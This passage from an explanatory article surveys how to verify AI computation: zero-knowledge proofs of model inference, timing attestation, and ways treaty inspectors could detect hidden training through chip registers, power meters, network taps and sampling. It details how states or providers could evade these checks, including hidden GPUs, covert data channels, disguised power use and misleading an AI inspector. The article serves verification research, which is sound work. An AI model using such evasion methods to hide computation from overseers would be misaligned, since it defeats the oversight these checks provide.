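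Proof systems apply related tests to the committed values, so A never needs the matrices. A zero-knowledge system also masks the values A sees so that they reveal nothing about the weights. A still knows the prompt and the reply, and may learn the model's general design.

### How much a proof costs

At the start of 2025, Arun and colleagues estimated that producing such a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program. Two systems published in November 2026 are much faster. One is FlashProve, from Anthropic and several academic and commercial partners. The other is from the company MoonMath.ai, and Solberg (2026) describes it in *Sable*.

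| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, with 400 billion weights, of which each token uses about 17 billion | Qwen2.5-32B, with 32.5 billion weights |
| Longest text tested | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Tokens proved per second on one GPU | About 110 | 41 to 65 |
| GPU time compared with running the model | 70 to 95 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of a proof | About 19 megabytes | 141 to 363 megabytes |
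| Time to check it on one processor core | 21 seconds | 19 to 40 seconds |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The slowdowns aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic's baseline was a standard program for running models, while Solberg's was software built for Sable's whole-number model. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), FlashProve also takes about 39 minutes to prepare each model, and that preparation lasts for roughly 16 million requests. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model. FlashProve would take about nine seconds.

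Solberg puts the cost of proving a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents. That would be negligible for two firms negotiating a licence, but a company that answers a billion such requests a day would spend $64 million a day on proofs. Sable also suits only models with public weights, because about 20,000 of its proofs would reveal a secret model's weights.

The whole-number version is also a different model from the one that companies normally serve. Sable's version agreed with the original on the most likely token at 86.3 per cent of positions in a standard text, and scored 81.8 per cent on a general knowledge test, compared with 83.2 for the original. Solberg reports that FlashProve's version differed from the 16-bit model at 6.8 and 9.4 per cent of positions in two sets of text. If 7 per cent of tokens differ independently, a 100-token reply matches in full about once in 1,400 tries. Consistent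 with this, Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that none of 192 ordinary replies matched FlashProve's model at every position. An honest provider would therefore have to serve the whole-number model to be able to prove its replies.

A also needs to know which part of the reply a proof covers. FlashProve's main benchmark checked one token per request. An optional setting checks every token at about the same speed, but applies a looser rule. It does not check random sampling. Sable covers the whole reply, including the random choices and where the model stopped.

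*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to avoid the whole-number model. The provider runs its normal software, commits to a record of the run, and proves that randomly chosen parts are correct within rounding. But with the default settings, a provider could skip almost half of the computation, or replace almost half of the tokens, and still pass. Lowering both limits to 10 per cent requires 2,073 samples instead of 315 and makes a proof about 6.6 times as expensive. Song argues that the default settings are enough to catch the common ways of saving money, such as using a smaller model for the whole reply. They would be much less useful against a counterpart who wants to change one important sentence.

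Another shortcut is to commit to the whole record but reveal only a few paths through it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* reports a commitment time of 5.8 milliseconds for this method on a Llama model with 7 billion weights, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof by an older system. A false value outside the revealed paths can go undetected, and the verifier sees some of the weights. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) notes that similar methods can also accept a record with invalid work outside the part they check.

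Training runs are still far too large to prove in full. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that proving the operations it covers took 130.6 seconds for one 512-token sample on a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, proving a trillion tokens would take about 8,000 years on the same hardware. An inspector could ask for proofs of a few samples, or recompute those samples on a trusted machine with much less computation.

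### A challenge with a deadline

In timing-based attestation, A sends a random number to a program on B's machine. The program uses it to compute a checksum of its own code in memory, and A measures how long the answer takes. If B has altered the code, it can still produce the right checksum by reading from a clean copy, but the extra instructions delay the answer. This method doesn't require a certified key or a second run of the work. *SAGE* (2022) describes such a checksum program for NVIDIA's Ampere GPUs, the generation before Hopper.

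Suppose the genuine program answers in 1 second, a doctored one takes 1.1 seconds, and A accepts answers within 1.05 seconds. If B secretly uses a chip that is 20 per cent faster, the doctored program answers in 0.92 seconds and passes. B can also keep the slower GPU and forward A's number to an untouched GPU in the next rack. Over a local network, forwarding adds far less than the 0.05 seconds of slack.

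*Remote Attestation* (2021), a survey, lists the assumptions that such methods need. The prover must have no help from other devices, and nobody can find a faster way to compute the checksum or split the work among several processors. These assumptions are reasonable for a small device on an engineer's desk, but B may own thousands of GPUs. An inspector would have to disconnect the tested machine from all others and confirm which chip was inside. These methods could still help with old GPUs that have no TEE, if inspectors are already in the room.

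### Which check suits which deal

| Method | What A has to trust | Cost | Secrecy | When A can detect cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware attestation | The chip maker, and that nobody has broken B's TEE | Usually a few per cent | Keeps A's data from B | Before A sends its secret |
| Recomputation | The machine that repeats the work | The sampled work again, and slower arithmetic if results must match exactly | Whoever repeats the work needs the inputs and weights, unless a TEE hides them | After the run |
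| Zero-knowledge proof | The cryptography and the checking software | About 40 to 95 times the GPU time in the newest systems | Hides B's weights from A, but not A's data from B | After the run, but before A acts on the result |
| Timing challenge | That B has no faster chip, shortcut or helper | A few seconds of computing | None by itself | Before A sends its secret |

The pricing program takes only an instant to recompute. Before the deal, each firm can give the other a hash of its limit combined with a long random number. Without the random number, B could hash every plausible price until it found A's limit. After the deal, an auditor whom both firms trust receives the limits and random numbers, checks them against the hashes, and repeats the calculation.

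But A mainly worries that B will read A's limit, and the auditor can't detect that, because a program that also logs the limit gives the same price. A proof has the same weakness, since B needs A's limit to produce it. Recomputation and proofs can replace attestation as evidence that the price is right, but they can't keep A's limit secret.

For a program this small, the firms could avoid the TEE by using secure two-party computation. Each firm encrypts its own input, and the two computers work out the price together without revealing either firm's limit to the other. The encrypted copies in Aumann and Lindell's model are used for this kind of computation. The pricing program needs only a few hundred logical operations, which ordinary computers can carry out this way in well under a second. A negotiating agent based on a language model needs billions of operations for every token, so a TEE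 is still much more practical for such an agent.

The firms could combine the methods for such an agent. The TEE would protect their secrets during the talks, and the agent would run on software that always adds numbers in the same order, so an auditor could later repeat any part of the conversation exactly. If B didn't want to show anyone its model, it could supply a proof instead. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) proved a complete run of a coding assistant in 99.74 seconds, and checking the proof took 0.28 seconds.

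A check after the fact may still be early enough for a treaty inspector. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives the example of a rule that states may deploy powerful models widely only after evaluating their risks. A state could attach proofs to a sample of replies to show that the evaluated model produced them. Recomputation on the inspector's own chips would take less computation, but the state would have to let those chips process its weights. Neither method gives the inspector any information about a training run that the state never declared.

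## Finding work done outside the attested program

Suppose a treaty bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, and a state has a data centre with 10,000 GPUs that each do 10¹⁵ operations a second. The state runs approved programs on 9,900 of them and gives inspectors a true attestation report for each one. On the other 100 it trains a forbidden model. Those 100 GPUs do 10¹⁷ operations a second between them, so they reach the limit in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. (This is roughly the peak speed of an H100. Real training usually achieves less than half of it, so the run might take most of a year.)

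The state could also hide the work on machines that do send reports, by starting a second virtual machine beside the attested one or by switching programs between two checks. Every report would still be true, but the inspectors would have no assurance that the state's declarations cover all the work done on its hardware, a property called completeness.

How much hidden work they can tolerate depends on the limit:

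| Hidden share of the 10,000 GPUs | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.2 years | 32 years |
| 1% | 116 days | 3.2 years |
| 10% | 12 days | 116 days |

Under a limit of 10²⁵ operations, inspectors could overlook 1 per cent of this data centre for three years. But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations, so the treaty would probably have to lower its limit over time. Inspectors would then have to find smaller amounts of hidden work.

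The licence deal doesn't need completeness, because only the attested copy of the pricing program can decrypt A's limit. Claims that a verifier can check one case at a time, such as that a certain model wrote a certain reply, don't need it either. A promise not to do something, such as a limit on training or a ban on using AI for cyberattacks, does need it, because the promise covers every chip the state has. A rule that states must evaluate their models before deploying them widely also needs completeness, because a state could deploy a second model without declaring it.

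*Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides completeness into ruling out undeclared work in known data centres and ruling out undeclared data centres. A state that cheats will do so where inspectors are less likely to notice. If they would catch hidden work in a known data centre 95 per cent of the time but find a secret data centre only 20 per cent of the time, the state will build a secret one, and the treaty's real detection rate will be about 20 per cent.

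### Keeping a register of chips

Inspectors can look for secret data centres or track the chips that would go into them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend both but expect more from tracking chips. Inspectors may not be able to tell an AI data centre from other industrial buildings in satellite images, and a state can spread one training run over many small sites. But only a few companies make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could register each chip at the factory and track it from there. At declared sites, they would count the chips, check their identities, install cameras and monitor the entrances.

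Network delay could also show roughly where a chip is, if the chip signs its replies to servers around the world. But a state that extracts the signing key, as Chuang and colleagues did from an Intel processor, can answer from anywhere.

A register misses chips sold before it began, smuggled chips, and chips from a factory that nobody declared. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, add that the best gaming GPUs are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, so inspectors might have to track those too. The number of chips also makes the search harder. NVIDIA shipped nearly 4 million data-centre GPUs in 2023, according to an estimate cited in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, and the 100 hidden GPUs in the example are about one in 40,000 of those. Even a perfect register shows only where a chip is, so inspectors still have to find out what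 it computes.

### Measuring power and traffic

An H100 uses up to 700 watts, so 10,000 of them use about 7 megawatts. The hidden 100 account for 70 kilowatts. If the inspectors can predict the data centre's consumption only to within 2 per cent, their uncertainty is about 140 kilowatts, twice the hidden load.

A meter on every server would reveal work on GPUs that the state had declared idle. To hide that work, the state would therefore claim that an approved job was using all 10,000 GPUs when it needed only 9,900. The job would then look about 1 per cent slower than necessary. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes looking for jobs that run too slowly or use too much power, but lists estimating how fast a job should run as an unsolved problem. It describes these methods as likely to suit treaties that can tolerate a fairly large margin of error.

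Training and answering questions draw power in different patterns, so a meter might reveal which of the two a chip is doing. Scher and Thiergart think a state could easily disguise this, for instance by running its training 20 per cent slower, which would lengthen a hidden run from 116 days to 145. Inspectors could make the disguise harder by reading the code once while recording the power use of an approved job, then comparing later readings with that record.

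Another method is to limit traffic between groups of GPUs. The state divides its GPUs into pods of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each pod and a slow one to the outside. A connection of 10 megabits a second can carry about 300,000 tokens every second, enough to answer users' questions. But GPUs training one model across several pods have to keep exchanging updates. For a model with 100 billion weights of two bytes each, one full update is 200 gigabytes and would take about 44 hours to send. Scher and Thiergart consider limiting traffic this way one of the most promising methods if states need verification soon, because it requires only small changes to existing equipment, plus inspections and cameras, and the inspectors never see any code.

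Slow connections between pods limit the size of a training run but don't rule out hidden runs. A single pod of 128 GPUs can reach 10²⁴ operations in about 90 days without exchanging anything with other pods. New training methods that send updates less often would weaken the limit. A connection slow enough to prevent training may also be too slow for images and video.

### Asking the chips themselves

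Inspectors need power meters mainly because they can't trust the performance counters in existing GPUs. Ansari notes that the chip's firmware can access those counters.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a stronger version, in which the chip signs a certificate for every job it runs. Its startup software would have to prevent the state from deleting a certificate or running a job without one. This would give inspectors more detail than any other method. But they would have to trust the AI chip, which a rival may have made, and current chips are probably not secure enough. The paper estimates that replacing 4 million of them would cost $120 billion. Chips without the feature would issue no certificates, so inspectors would still need the register.

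### Filling the memory

A hidden model has to be stored somewhere. In a memory challenge, inspectors fill a server's memory with random data that can't be compressed, then demand randomly chosen pieces of it at short notice. If the state has kept a forbidden model in part of the memory, some of the random data won't fit and has to be fetched from somewhere slower. According to Cankaya, reading a server's own memory takes about 100 nanoseconds. Fetching the data from another server's memory takes 1,000 to 2,000 nanoseconds, and even a very fast disk takes about 3,000.

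Filling the memory also erases whatever was there. If inspectors did this every month, a hidden training run would lose its progress unless the state had first copied it to another machine. But approved work has to stop while the memory is being filled, for tens of minutes if inspectors fill only a pod's working memory and for hours if they also fill its disks.

The method does not show what the processors did between challenges. Cankaya also knows of no experiment in which anyone reliably distinguished one server's memory from its neighbour's by timing replies over a network. Until someone does, inspectors would have to disconnect a server from the others before testing it.

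### Recording all traffic and checking it later

Hidden work is of little use to a state if the results can't leave the machine. Cankaya's draft proposal therefore concentrates on the cables. Inspectors keep a hash of everything that enters or leaves a pod, and the state must later be able to explain any part of it. The process has six steps:

1. Simple devices called network taps copy all traffic on the fibre-optic links into and out of each pod. They hash it in small groups of packets, without interpreting the contents.
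2. The taps send only the hashes to the inspectors. A splitter gives the state the same signal, so it can recompute the hashes and confirm that the taps have sent nothing else.
3. The state keeps the traffic itself in readable form, along with a list of which hashes belong to which job.
4. Whenever they like, even months later, the inspectors choose some hashes at random and send their choice through a one-way link to an isolated room in the state's data centre.
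5. The state supplies the matching traffic. At least three small computer clusters in the room, one trusted by the state, one by the inspectors and one by a third party, check it against the hashes. Each then repeats the declared work and looks for forbidden uses.
6. The clusters compare their verdicts, and a result leaves the room only if they agree. If they find nothing wrong, it can be as short as the list of hashes they checked.

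Suppose a hidden model answers a question and the answer crosses a tap. The inspectors then have its hash, so the state can't retract it. The state might list the answer as the work of an approved model. If the inspectors choose that hash to check, the clusters run the approved model on the declared question, get a different text and report a mismatch. If the state can't produce traffic that matches the hash, it fails the check.

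In this design, neither side has to trust a chip made by the other. They only have to trust simple parts without any logic, such as fibre splitters, which an inspector can examine under a microscope.

Much of the design is meant to stop the inspectors' devices from leaking the state's secrets. For instance, the taps don't timestamp their messages, because the last digits of a timestamp could carry hidden data. A device could also hide data in the exact timing or colour of its light, so the state converts each outgoing signal to electricity and back to light, and can send it on at irregular intervals. The inspectors' device receives a copy of the new signal, so it can check that the state hasn't changed the message.

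The inspectors' cluster also needs fast processors to rerun large models, and the only suitable ones may come from a supplier the inspectors distrust. A small trusted computer therefore gives these processors the inputs but withholds the output that the state declared, so a compromised processor can't copy it.

### What nobody has tested

Cankaya lists many open questions about the proposal. Its most basic assumption is that the clusters can account for all the traffic leaving a pod from the traffic that entered it. Much of that traffic has nothing to do with running models, such as engineers' logins, file transfers and server management messages, and nobody has shown that a state could reproduce or account for all of it. The cost is also uncertain, because nobody has published what the traffic of a large AI data centre consists of. Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10 per cent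 as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 per cent.

The second assumption is that no data bypasses the taps. A server could send data by radio or through its power cable. Cankaya thinks blocking every such channel is unrealistic and suggests keeping them below a few kilobits a second. At 1 kilobit a second, smuggling out a model with 100 billion two-byte weights would take about 50 years. But the same channel can carry about 20 words a second, enough for a hidden model to answer questions. The defence would therefore work much better against the theft of a secretly trained model than against secret use of one.

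Ordinary traffic can also carry hidden messages in its timing or in the labels on its packets. Researchers have used a programmable network switch to build a device that removes these messages. For a treaty, Cankaya wants a device with its functions fixed in hardware, but nobody has built one.

The isolated room depends on the three clusters not sharing a flaw, and on guards who stop either side from cheating. The state can also buy the same equipment, practise attacks on it in secret, and then try only those that worked reliably. Each attempt would still have to defeat every layer of protection at once.

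Rerunning a model can show that it wrote a text, but someone still has to decide whether the text was part of a forbidden use. This last part of the check may be the hardest to make reliable. Cankaya suggests using AI inspectors, since human ones would see the state's secrets, but a text written to mislead an AI inspector might get past it.

### How many samples are enough

Inspectors don't have to check everything. If a fraction f of the hashes covers undeclared work and they check n hashes at random, the chance that they find at least one of those is

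1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

| Hashes checked | f = 1% | f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 299 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

The total number of hashes hardly matters, so 299 checks work as well for a billion hashes as for a million. The formula assumes that a check never misses a violation. If checks miss half of the violations, inspectors need 598 checks.

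Inspectors can also easily overstate f by using the hidden training run's share of the computing, 1 per cent, instead of its share of the traffic, which may be far smaller. Suppose the data centre sends out a million gigabytes during the 116 days, and the forbidden run's only contribution is the finished model, at 200 gigabytes. Then f is 0.02 per cent, and 299 checks have only a 6 per cent chance of finding the run. The inspectors would need about 15,000 checks for a 95 per cent chance.

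Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the isolated room. Cankaya calculates that 100 GPUs in a fleet of 200,000 could prove about 11,000 requests a day, using an older proof system and a model with 13 billion weights. If every proof succeeded, inspectors could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of the requests broke the rules. But they would have to choose the requests from the taps' complete record, because checking requests from the state's own list would not show them anything about those the state had left out.

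### Telling a fault from a violation

Inspectors can't tell from a mismatched hash alone whether the state cheated, a memory chip failed or the checking software has a bug. If an honest data centre fails one check in 10,000 and inspectors make 299 checks a day, they will see about 11 false alarms a year. The treaty will soon collapse if they treat each one as a violation, but if they excuse them all, the state can pass off its cheating as faults.

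Inspectors can respond to a mismatch by drawing more samples from the same period, because they already hold the hashes. For the same reason, the state can't improve its record after the first alarm. In another 3,000 checks, an honest state would have 0.3 mismatches on average, compared with about 3.3 for a state that had hidden its work behind 0.1 per cent of the hashes. Further sampling works less well if the violation left only a few traces, or if a single fault damaged many records at once.

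Cankaya wants both sides to test the system beforehand to learn which faults are common, and to agree on an investigation that always ends in a finding of either error or cheating. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists possible steps for such an investigation. Inspectors would first ask for an explanation, then investigate more closely. After that, they could demand more intrusive checks in one place, ask the state to pause the suspect computers, or impose a partial penalty.

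The inspected state has to watch for suspicious faults too. If the inspectors' cluster deliberately gives a wrong verdict, the three clusters disagree and no result leaves the room. The missing result can carry one bit of secret information, so the two sides need to agree on how many such faults they will accept before they examine the cluster.

### Combining the methods

Because every method misses something, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical: security features in the AI chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence services. According to the paper, the layers that rely on people could start with little preparation, but states will probably be able to get around the technical ones until researchers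 have made much more progress.

The sampling formula can be used to estimate roughly how much whistleblowers could add to detection. If each person who knows about a violation has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that somebody reports is 94 per cent in a group of 287, the number of contributors OpenAI listed for GPT-4. With ten carefully chosen people, it is less than 10 per cent. A hidden run on 100 GPUs might not need more than ten people, and AI systems that do engineering work could reduce the number further.

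Harack and colleagues put more weight on two technical systems, one using the confidential computing features of existing chips and the other using new devices in the network. Both produce hashes of the work, which the state must later match with the real data. The two could run side by side, and a state would then have to defeat both. But the first depends on the same TEEs that researchers have repeatedly broken, so the network devices would have to provide most of the assurance against a state.

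The secret data would then go to a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard. Cankaya prefers to examine the data where it is, so that it never leaves the state's own building, even in encrypted form. One shared site is easier to guard than an isolated room in every data centre, but a breach there could expose the secrets of every state that uses it.

The proposals also differ on how soon states could have a working system. Scher and Thiergart gave these rough estimates in November 2024:

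| Method | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Inspecting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras | Less than 1 year |
| Documenting every transfer of a chip from the factory onwards | 1 to 3 years |
| Designing and testing a secure processor that sits beside an existing AI chip | Less than 2 years |
| Checking a chip's location remotely | 2 to 4 years |
| Building the same kind of security into AI chips | 3 to 5 years |

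Harack and colleagues think that states can't verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They estimate that states could design, build and install devices outside the AI chips in as little as several months, while new features inside the chips would take several years. Several months seems optimistic for anything beyond a first installation. The taps between individual AI chips, which would reveal the most, require redesigned hardware, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, and precise monitoring might take a device for every chip, or millions of devices.

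The proposals also aim to detect different amounts of hidden work. Harack and colleagues assume that a state can train a model across many small sites with little loss of speed, so they want to verify small data centres too. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* covers only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. At the speeds in the example, 3,000 chips would do about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 116 days, so its scheme fits a treaty with a limit of about that many operations or more. Under a limit of 10²⁴, a state could break the treaty with 100 GPUs, which is fewer than the scheme is meant to detect.
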